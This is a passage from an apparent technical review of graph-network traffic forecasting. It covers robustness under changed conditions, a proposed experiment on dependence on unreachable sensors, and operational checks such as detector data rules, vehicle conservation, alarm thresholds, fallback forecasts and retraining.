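Other researchers have built networks around physical equations. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *STDEN*, argue that purely data-driven models will probably fail in situations missing from their training data. This is a motive for their design, and their experiments use Beijing taxi data from April to July 2015. They assign every road junction $i$ a hidden potential $z_i$, and treat the flow along a road as the difference between the potentials at its two ends, as if traffic ran downhill like water. The potentials change according to

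$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial t} = -\phi \odot (\alpha\,\Delta z)$$

where $\phi$ and $\alpha$ are learned numbers and $\Delta z$ compares each junction with its neighbours.

In an equation of this type, effects have no maximum speed. The same equation describes heat spreading through metal, where warming one end of a rod immediately has a tiny effect on the other end. A change in potential at one junction therefore immediately affects every connected junction, although the effect may be negligible far away. This means a model can follow a physical equation faithfully and still have a violation share above zero. Daganzo raised much the same objection to second-order traffic models.

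### Benchmarks with changed conditions

Recent benchmarks give strong evidence that forecasting models lose accuracy when conditions change. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (2024) tested models on six kinds of city data, including traffic speed, traffic flow and bike-sharing, from both the training year and later years. Most of the leading models did worse on the later years than a multi-layer perceptron, a simple neural network without graph layers. Slightly more dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved the later-year results on most datasets with little loss of accuracy in the training year.

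Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, also found a significant decline in forecasting performance on new traffic benchmarks. They propose a model that learns several graph generators and combines them into a new graph when the environment changes. They therefore treat outdated links between sensors as the problem, whether the links are long or short.

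Both results fit the idea that networks learn temporary relations between sensors, but they fit other explanations equally well. New ramps, new detectors and changed travel habits alter relations between neighbouring sensors as well as distant ones, and the success of dropout suggests ordinary overfitting.

*SIMBAD* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) may be a counter-example. The model is designed for irregular traffic caused by unexpected events. It compares current readings with those from earlier periods, such as the previous day, and relies less on the earlier readings when the two differ. It still uses a learned graph in which any sensor can link to any other. Lee and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.12 percent over the best rival. Its errors also grow less than those of ASTGCN, an older network, as traffic departs further from its usual cycle.

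So a model can apparently gain robustness without giving up distant links, but the evidence is limited. Most of the models compared with SIMBAD can also use distant sensors, so the comparison doesn't show how SIMBAD would have performed without them. The forecasts cover the next hour, and over that span the reachability rule excludes few upstream readings and none that are a day old. Still, SIMBAD's five-minute forecasts probably have some impossible dependence, because its attention layers compare the recent readings of all sensors.

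Losing sensors is another kind of changed condition. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) removed increasing numbers of sensors at the time of forecasting, from none to all of them. The models that were most accurate with complete data often deteriorated most sharply, while some less accurate ones held up better. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model that relies on many other sensors loses more of the information it uses when they are missing. But losing nearby sensors also reduces accuracy, and may reduce it more than losing distant ones.

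The main obstacle to testing forecasts during incidents has been a lack of data. *Towards Resilient Transportation* (2025) reports that existing methods work well for regular patterns but struggle when accidents disrupt traffic, and that most public datasets contain little information on incidents. Fan and Li (2026), in *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting*, have since released a large dataset that aligns incident records in time with traffic readings. These records could supply the cases the incident test needs.

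Nobody appears to have correlated violation share with later error on any of these benchmarks. The closest measure in use is He and colleagues' overlap score, which they present as a sign that a model is trustworthy. But a model with a high score would still need to be tested under new conditions.

### The same share under different changes

The two-corridor example shows why such a correlation may not be simple. One model uses both corridors and has a violation share of 50 percent, while the other uses only corridor A and has a share of zero. The next table gives their root-mean-square errors in km/h for ordinary mornings and three kinds of change, calculated from the same made-up numbers as before.

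| Condition | Uses A and B (share 50%) | Uses only A (share 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mornings | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Demand on the two corridors becomes unrelated | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| A crash slows B by 50 km/h | 17.6 | 6.1 |
| Regional demand varies twice as much | 6.5 | 7.5 |

In the second row, the corridors still vary as much as before but no longer together, as might happen in a holiday week. B's reading is then pure noise for predicting A. A crash near B is worse because it adds more noise. In both cases, the model with the high violation share loses more accuracy.

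The last row shows the opposite result for a hypothetical stormy winter, when regional demand swings twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 10 km/h instead of 5. Both models become less accurate, but the one that uses B loses much less accuracy because it has two measurements of the regional swing. A rule that always prefers the lower violation share would pick the less accurate model here.

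Violation share measures how exposed a model is to a change in the relation between distant places, but not how likely that change is or which direction it will take. It should therefore correlate positively with later error for local disruptions at distant places, and weakly or negatively for events that affect the whole region.

### An experiment that would measure the link

Comparing published models would not settle the matter, since they differ in size, inputs and training as well as in violation share. A better experiment would take one network that can link any two sensors, such as MTGNN, and change only its use of unreachable readings:

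1. **Create models with different shares.** Add a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the absolute gradients of the unreachable readings, and train the network at several strengths with several seeds each. To save time, each training batch can compute the penalty for a few random targets.
2. **Add a placebo.** Train other versions with the same kind of penalty on a set of *reachable* readings whose scores, in the unpenalised model, add up to as much as those of the unreachable ones. Any penalty simplifies a network, and this shows how much simplification alone achieves.
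3. **Measure the share first.** Compute it on weekdays that the models have not seen, before anyone looks at the results under new conditions. Otherwise the share describes a failure that has already happened and does not predict one.
4. **Test each kind of change separately.** Use weekends at the same hours as the training data, region-wide storms, a later year, and incidents near distant sensors that left the target unaffected.
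5. **Compare across models.** For each kind of change, fit

$$E^{\text{new}}_m = a + b\,V_m + c\,E^{\text{old}}_m + \varepsilon_m$$

where $V_m$ is the violation share of model $m$, $E^{\text{old}}_m$ its error on ordinary days, $E^{\text{new}}_m$ its error under the new condition and $\varepsilon_m$ what the formula leaves unexplained. The coefficient $b$ shows whether the share predicts anything that ordinary accuracy doesn't. The fit should be repeated with the share replaced by its amount in km/h.

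The experiment needs about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the 5 percent significance level, and about 85 models for a correlation of 0.3. MTGNN trains about as fast as STGCN, so training 85 models for 200 passes each would take under three hours. Even if the penalty tripled that time, they would all finish within a working day.

Choosing the test data takes more care than training the models. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the paths of individual vehicles, offers a useful method. It scores every scenario on a chosen property, holds back those at the extreme end for testing, and trains on the rest. All the data come from the same source, so only the chosen property differs by design. For road sensors, the score for each day could be the average gap between the target's deviation from its usual speed and the distant sensors'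 deviations from theirs. Holding back the tenth of days with the largest gaps would produce a test set in which the common cause no longer makes speeds at the target and the distant sensors change together. Some of those days will be hard to forecast for other reasons, such as a crash at the target, so the models with the strongest penalty have to be tested on the same days.

Simulation can supply incident data that real records lack. *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* trains on 80 simulations without incidents and 360 with a blocked road, covering 12 locations, three durations and ten random seeds. One of its tests blocks the road for 40 minutes at 30 locations not used in training. The same design would work for violation shares if the evaluator ran each incident with and without the blockage, using the same random seed. The difference between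 the two runs at the target would be the incident's true effect there. If that effect is zero for the next five minutes, any difference between the model's forecasts for the two runs over that period is an error. The evaluator can compare the size of this error, in km/h, with the violation share measured beforehand.

If $b$ were positive for distant incidents and negative for storms, as in the two-corridor example, operators could use the share as a warning of forecast failure only for local disruptions. If $b$ were positive for every kind of change, and clearly larger than in the placebo models, a high share would be a reason to reject a model before running it on live traffic.

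## Checking forecasts in daily operation

A model that passes every test before release can still fail when a sensor breaks, a lane closes or drivers change their habits. The system keeps producing forecasts, and the bad ones may look the same as good ones.

### Why failures stay silent

A neural network produces a forecast from any input of the right size, even all zeros, so bad readings don't cause an error message. Operators can compare a forecast with the true value only once the forecast horizon has passed. If the hour-ahead forecast from 8:00 is wrong, they find out at 9:00, when a system with five-minute steps has already issued twelve more forecasts, possibly with the same fault. If the target sensor has broken down, they never get the true value. If they divert traffic to avoid a forecast jam and no jam appears, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the diversion worked.

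Network averages hide failures at single sensors. On the crash morning described earlier, the remote rule's forecast for sensor A was wrong by 56 km/h. If the other 206 sensors in the network have an average error of 5 km/h, including sensor A raises the average only to 5.25 km/h. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, measured the same effect after introducing false readings at a few sensors. The error at the targeted links grew several-fold, while the network-wide error barely changed.

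An error averaged over the whole day can also overstate a model's advantage at peak times. *Real-Time Spatio-Temporal Forecasting with Dynamic Urban Event and Vehicle-Level Flow Information*, by Conlan, Oakley and colleagues, describes Foresight, a forecasting system built with the transport authority for the English West Midlands. In the paper's tests of forecasts of vehicle counts an hour ahead, the graph network DCRNN's error was 23 percent lower than an LSTM's over all hours, but only 8 percent lower in the morning peak, when operators need the forecasts most.

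A wrong forecast can also be a plausible number, like the remote rule's 22 km/h.

A monitoring system therefore needs checks that can run before the true value is known. Some test the readings before they reach the model, some test each forecast before anyone uses it, and others test the model itself from time to time.

### Checks on incoming readings

Road agencies already have rules for finding bad detector data. Chen, Qin and colleagues developed a set for Wisconsin in *Designing a Comprehensive Procedure for Flagging Archived Traffic Data* (2019). *Improve Traffic Volume Estimates from MnDOT's Regional Traffic Management Center* (2020) describes a system Kwon built for Minnesota's transport department, which grades about 7,830 detectors every day as healthy, tolerable, impaired or nonfunctional. Many of the rules use occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle covers the detector.

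| Problem | Readings that count as suspect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | Speed above 100 mph, or flow above 3,100 vehicles an hour per lane | Chen and colleagues |
| Contradictory zeros | One of speed, flow and occupancy is zero, but not all three | Chen and colleagues |
| Overcounting | More than 25 vehicles in one lane in 30 seconds | Kwon |
| Stuck count | The same nonzero 30-second count for at least 10 minutes | Kwon |
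| Stuck "on" | Occupancy above 99 percent for at least 10 minutes | Kwon |
| Implausible vehicles | Implied average vehicle length outside 9 to 60 feet | Chen and colleagues |

The last rule checks average vehicle length, which is speed times occupancy divided by flow. At 60 mph, with 10 percent occupancy and 1,800 vehicles an hour, the length is 17.6 feet. If the detector measured speed and occupancy correctly but missed three quarters of the vehicles, the implied length would be 70 feet and the rule would flag the reading, but if it missed only half, the length would be 35 feet and the reading would pass.

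Chen and colleagues applied their procedure to one station on Interstate 94, where it flagged 16,204 records. Missing data accounted for 41.4 percent of these and repeated zero counts for 47.8 percent. The implied-length rule flagged another 6.9 percent, and the simple range limits flagged none. These percentages are shares of flagged records, not of confirmed faults. They also depend on the order of the tests, because a record that failed one test skipped the rest.

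Rules written for archived data need changes before they can run live. The test for repeated zeros uses the four intervals before and the four after the one being checked, and the test for sudden jumps in speed compares a reading with the average of the readings just before and after it. A live system has only the earlier readings, so it must either look back further or wait for the later ones.

California's freeway data system, PeMS, classifies each detector as good or bad using a full day of readings. As *Measuring Traffic* explains, it counts three kinds of suspicious sample: zero occupancy, occupancy without flow, and occupancy above 35 percent. It also calculates the entropy of the occupancy readings, which is zero if they never change. Because these calculations need a full day of data, PeMS uses yesterday's result today, so a detector that worked yesterday but fails at 6:00 this morning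 still counts as good during rush hour. The method also never flags a detector with only a moderate number of bad samples.

Some faults produce realistic readings. Caltrans' *Potential Erroneous Degradation of High Occupancy Vehicle (HOV) Facilities* (2022) deals with detectors in ordinary lanes that the system listed as carpool-lane detectors. Such a detector may work perfectly, but its readings are recorded for the wrong lane. Kwon's literature review cites a Californian study in which 15.6 percent of the loops on one stretch of road were mislabeled. A wrong label can also invalidate the reachability rule.

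The system should mark a flagged reading as missing instead of replacing it with zero, and keep that mark after filling the gap. Otherwise, the operator cannot tell which forecasts used filled-in readings.

### Checks on forecast values

The same limits on speed and flow apply to forecasts. *GSPINN* (Afolayan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that data-driven models can produce implausible values, such as speeds above the speed limit. Its training method penalizes travel-time predictions that move in the wrong direction when certain traffic variables change. A training penalty makes such errors less common but doesn't rule them out, so each forecast still needs a check. The upper bound on speed should be well above the speed limit, because drivers exceed it.

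A model that forecasts both speed and flow can produce values that are each possible but can't occur together. For example, a lane can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, and traffic can move at 10 km/h, but both at once would require 180 vehicles per kilometre, or one every 5.6 metres from front bumper to front bumper. If the cars were 4.5 metres long, they would be moving with gaps of about a metre between them.

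Historical data can provide narrower limits. For occupancies above 30 percent, Chen and colleagues fitted a band of plausible speeds:

$$\frac{798}{\text{occ}} - 10 \;<\; \text{speed (mph)} \;<\; \frac{1658}{\text{occ}} - 16$$

At 40 percent occupancy, speeds between 10 and 25 mph pass. These limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, so about 5 percent of the congested readings used for the fit fall outside the band even if nothing is wrong with them, which is too many for an alarm. The band applies to only one station, so other sites need their own.

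Another test compares the forecast with the latest reading at the target. It can catch the remote rule, which forecasts a fall from 84 to 22 km/h in five minutes. For measured speeds, Chen and colleagues flag deviations of more than 15 mph (24 km/h) from the neighbouring readings. A real queue can cause an equally sharp fall, so a jump in the forecast only justifies a closer look. The forecast is suspect if no sensor within reach of the target shows a slowdown.

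### Conservation of vehicles

In a made-up example, a section of road with no ramps holds 40 vehicles at 8:00. Over the next five minutes, 150 vehicles enter, and the model forecasts that 210 will leave. This is impossible because only $40 + 150 = 190$ vehicles can leave. A capacity check would not catch the error on a two-lane road, because 210 vehicles in five minutes is only 1,260 per lane per hour.

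If $n$ is the number of vehicles in the section at the start and $n_{\max}$ the most it can hold, then

$$n + \text{in} - n_{\max} \;\le\; \text{out} \;\le\; n + \text{in}$$

Suppose the section is half a kilometre long and each lane holds at most 120 vehicles per kilometre. Then $n_{\max}$ is 120, and at least 70 vehicles must leave or the others will not fit. The upper limit of 190 is higher than necessary because it includes vehicles that enter too late to reach the end of the section. At 105 km/h, the drive through takes 17 seconds. If vehicles enter at an even rate, about nine enter in the last 17 seconds, which lowers the limit to about 181.

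Detectors count only passing vehicles, so the system has to estimate how many are in the section. Adding entries and subtracting exits works only for a short time. If the exit detector misses 1 percent of 1,800 vehicles an hour, the error grows by 18 vehicles an hour and within seven hours exceeds what the section can hold. The system should therefore reset the estimate regularly, for example by multiplying measured density by the length of the section. It also needs a tolerance. With an allowance of 10 vehicles for the starting number and 2 for counting errors, the limit in the example becomes 202, and the forecast of 210 still fails.

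If the count of 150 entering vehicles is also a forecast, the check shows that the two forecasts contradict each other but not which one is wrong. The check does not work with models that forecast only speeds, such as the usual models for the Los Angeles and Bay Area data.

Kwon's system avoids the problem of the starting number by comparing totals for whole days, over which the vehicles inside a section hardly matter. It adds the traffic from entrance ramps to the upstream station's total, subtracts the traffic on exit ramps, and compares the result $v_1$ with the downstream total $v_2$:

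$$\text{difference} = \frac{|v_1 - v_2|}{(v_1 + v_2)/2}$$

In the Minnesota data, the difference was under 1 percent when all the detectors worked and typically over 5 percent when one was faulty. The same formula would work for a day's forecasts. Forecasts in which 5 percent of the traffic disappears between two stations are inconsistent, even if each value is possible on its own.

Such checks are less common than their simplicity suggests. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2007 review of nine American traffic archives found none that compared detectors at different locations. They also left these checks out of their own procedure, because users showed little interest and the checks are harder to program.

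### Runtime assertions

Software engineers have long used assertions, short tests inside a program that report when something that should always be true is false. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to learned models. Its assertions are functions that take a model's recent inputs and outputs and return a severity score, which is zero if the function finds no problem. One example reports when a car disappears from a single video frame and reappears in the next. The forecast checks above are also assertions in this sense.

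Kang and colleagues tested assertions on television news, driving data, video and heart recordings. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and 88 to 100 percent of the cases flagged were real errors. The model made some of these errors with high confidence, so a monitor that flags only uncertain outputs would have missed them. The percentages do not measure how many errors the assertions missed, so a model may still be making errors when nothing is flagged. The study did not include traffic forecasting. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review, cites runtime monitors for object detection, robot perception and reinforcement learning.

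### Checks on dependence

Checking whether a forecast depends on sensors too far away to matter requires running the model more than once. The most thorough option is to calculate the violation share, the fraction of the total dependence score that belongs to unreachable readings, for a daily sample of forecasts. For a sample with 20 targets and 12 forecast times, integrated gradients with 50 points require $20 \times 12 \times 50 = 12{,}000$ gradient calculations.

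Conlan and colleagues report that their neural networks take at most 2 seconds to make a forecast. If a gradient takes three times as long, computing 12,000 of them one after another would take 20 hours. A graphics card that computes 100 gradients in the time of one would finish in 12 minutes. Checking all 207 targets every five minutes would take about 250 times as much computation, so sampling is the sensible choice.

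The replacement test described earlier takes less computation. The system swaps all of a target's unreachable readings for those from a comparable day. For the 20 targets, this takes 20 extra runs, or 40 seconds at 2 seconds each. Foresight allows up to 48 seconds for a complete forecasting cycle, so the total would be about a minute and a half, which fits into a five-minute step.

One run can also test many targets. The system copies readings from a real jam into the latest data from one freeway corridor's sensors, then checks every target that traffic at those sensors could not affect in time. With ten corridors and one run per five-minute step, the check covers the network every 50 minutes.

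Such a check is most useful during a real incident. On the crash morning, replacing sensor B's latest reading with its usual value changes the remote rule's forecast for A by 56 km/h. Unless a message sign or signal links the two places, this change is a strong reason to raise an alarm, five minutes before the true value for A arrives.

### Setting alarm thresholds

Some limits need only an allowance for measurement error, such as the 190 vehicles in the conservation example. Other checks, such as those for sudden jumps and for dependence, need a threshold that separates unusual results from everyday ones. To find it, operators can run the check for several normal weeks without raising alarms and record the results. Those weeks should include ordinary crashes and rain, so that the alarm doesn't sound at every minor incident.

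A network of 207 sensors with 288 forecasts a day requires 59,616 checks a day. If the threshold is the 99.9th percentile of normal results, about 60 checks a day will exceed it even when nothing is wrong. Limiting false alarms to one a week requires a false-alarm probability of about 2.4 in a million per check. Four normal weeks contain 1.7 million checks, of which only about four would be that extreme, so a threshold estimated from them would be very uncertain.

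Requiring three high results in a row reduces false alarms, but less than it would if results were independent, because forecasts five minutes apart share most of their input. With independent results, the probability would be $0.001^3$, or about one false alarm in 46 years. If a high result instead has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, the rule produces about seven false alarms a day. A better approach is to apply the complete alarm rule to normal weeks, count the alarms and adjust the rule until the number is acceptable, then check the adjusted rule on normal weeks not used for the adjustment.

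For some input checks, theory can provide the threshold. Chen and colleagues assume that vehicles arrive at random, so a sensor that averages $m$ vehicles per interval records zero with probability $e^{-m}$. At five vehicles per interval, that probability is 0.7 percent. The chance of more than one zero in eight intervals is then 0.12 percent, and the chance of more than two is 0.002 percent. Chen and colleagues accept a false-flag probability of 0.1 percent, so their rule allows two zeros. At one vehicle per interval, zeros are common enough that the rule has to allow seven.

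The daily violation share has far fewer normal values to compare with. If the alarm threshold is the highest share in 28 comparable normal days, the next normal day has a 1 in 29 chance of exceeding it, or about one false alarm a month. Weekends need a separate threshold because their normal share may differ. With only eight weekend days in the sample, the next normal weekend day has a 1 in 9 chance of exceeding that threshold.

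Thresholds don't transfer well from one data stream to another. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that an alarm calibrated to stay quiet on one simulated stream could go off repeatedly on another. Each sensor, or at least each group of similar sensors, should therefore have its own threshold.

Alarms also differ in urgency. A page by FHWA, the American federal highway agency, shows Virginia's data-quality software, which sorts its messages into questions, advisories, warnings and errors. A forecasting system could use the same levels:

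| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Violation share above its normal range | An analyst looks at it the next working day |
| Advisory | One stuck sensor, with healthy ones nearby | Mark its readings as missing and order a repair |
| Warning | A distant incident moves a forecast it cannot affect | Use a simpler forecast and tell the operator |
| Error | A forecast breaks conservation or a speed limit of the model's range | Withhold the value and use a simpler forecast |

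### Responding to an alarm

The first response to a serious alarm is to switch to a simpler forecast that does not use the suspect readings. The choice of forecast depends on the horizon, as shown by the errors Conlan and colleagues report for vehicle counts. They fitted ARIMA, a classical statistical model, to each sensor's own recent history.

| Forecast | 15 min, all hours | 60 min, all hours | 15 min, peak | 60 min, peak |
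|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCRNN, a graph network | 13.0 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| ARIMA | 17.2 | 27.3 | 24.0 | 49.5 |
| Historical average | 28.2 | 28.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |

ARIMA is a reasonable substitute when forecasting 15 minutes ahead. At an hour ahead, it is barely better than the historical average, and during peak hours it is worse. If the target's own sensor is broken, the remaining options are the historical average or a forecast from working sensors nearby.

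Switching to ARIMA when the graph network is working properly adds about 4 vehicles to the error at 15 minutes. If switching reduces the error by 40 when the network is failing, it lowers the average error as long as at least one alarm in ten is real. Operators can therefore accept quite a few false alarms if the switch is automatic, but not if a person has to respond to each one.

The system should show the operator which forecast it changed, why, and what replaced it. It should also save the inputs, the model version, and the original and replacement forecasts, because an analyst cannot reconstruct the failure without them. The analyst then decides whether a flagged dependence reflects a data error, a wrong reachability limit, a harmless proxy or a fragile shortcut.

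### Drift detection and retraining

Retraining is the usual remedy when traffic has changed permanently. Drift detectors are designed to find such changes automatically. ADWIN, a common one, keeps a window of recent forecast errors, splits it into an older and a newer part, and signals drift if the average errors of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain. It needs the true values to compute these errors, so it always lags behind the forecasts by at least the forecast horizon.

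Dasari compared ADWIN with two other policies, retraining on a fixed schedule and retraining when the average error passes a threshold. Each policy had a limited number of retrainings, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. When the model did not learn between retrainings, the fixed schedule was best for both sudden and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the simulated data. The error threshold used most of its retrainings on noise before anything had changed, and ADWIN missed gradual change. ADWIN and the error threshold did better than the fixed schedule only when conditions switched back and forth, as they do between weekdays and weekends. When the model updated after every observation, the choice of policy made no practical difference.

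These results come from simple linear classifiers on simulated data, network intrusions and loan defaults, so they may not hold for a large traffic network. But they give no reason to assume a drift detector is better than weekly retraining.

Missing data can also interrupt drift detection. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) describes a computer-capacity forecasting system that retrains when it detects drift. Its detector cannot work when a sample is missing and has to wait for the next one. On a road network, a sensor failure could therefore stop the drift detector just when the forecasts are at risk.

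Retraining alone may not remove an impossible dependence, because the new data may contain the same shared routine. After a dependence alarm, the developers also have to change the model's inputs and repeat the dependence test before release. Until then, the simpler forecast should stay in use for the affected targets.

### Faulty and tampered sensors

If a forecast depends on a distant sensor, a fault in that sensor or tampering with it can change the forecast. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of an undetected fault on any given day, independently of the others. A forecast that depends on 10 sensors then has at least one faulty input on about 10 percent of days, and a forecast that depends on 200 sensors has one on about 87 percent. Most of these faults will barely affect the forecast, but operators have to maintain and protect every sensor it depends on.

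Random noise only modestly reduces average accuracy. In *HAGCN* (2022), training with the stronger of two noise levels raised the errors of three networks by 8 to 12 percent. On one of the two datasets, the paper's own model had the largest increase, 9.7 percent, although the paper presents it as the most stable. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) reports a large gap between its own model and the others when data are missing.

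Coordinated false readings are more dangerous, and in Zhang's robustness study they increased forecast errors several-fold. They can resemble real congestion, so range checks may not catch them. Zhang's defence scores each sensor by how well its readings agree with its neighbours and with the direction of traffic, then passes the score to the forecasting model. It reduced the damage more than the best competing defence in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The main tests used false readings on or next to the targeted road, so they do not show how much a distant sensor could affect the forecast. An operator can measure that with the corridor check. The cap on distant readings described earlier would limit the effect of both faults and real crashes.

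### How deployed systems are monitored

The agency systems in Wisconsin, Minnesota and California check detectors, not forecasts. Minnesota's system was built mainly for planners who need reliable traffic counts, and it gives each detector a daily grade.

Published accounts of live forecasting systems mostly cover accuracy and updates. Torrent-Fontbona, Toribio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Traffic Forecasting*, describe a system by the software company Aimsun on about 50 kilometres of the C-32 motorway south of Barcelona. It tracks how well its forecasts fit the measured traffic and updates only the parts of the model that need it, usually with as little as two weeks of new data. In tests on data from Perth and Oxfordshire, forecasts stayed accurate through the Covid lockdowns with these updates but became less accurate without them. This account comes from the vendor and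 doesn't include how often the monitoring raised false alarms or missed a failure.

Foresight can test a new model in a separate environment before using it for live forecasts, and can retrain models automatically, for example once a week. Conlan and colleagues evaluated peak hours separately, which reduces the risk that a good daily average hides poor rush-hour forecasts. They do not describe a check on individual live forecasts.

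No published account of a deployed traffic forecasting system appears to describe a check of which sensors its forecasts depend on. Operators may run such checks without publishing them, but there is no public record of how often the checks would raise an alarm on a working road network, or how many of those alarms would be real.
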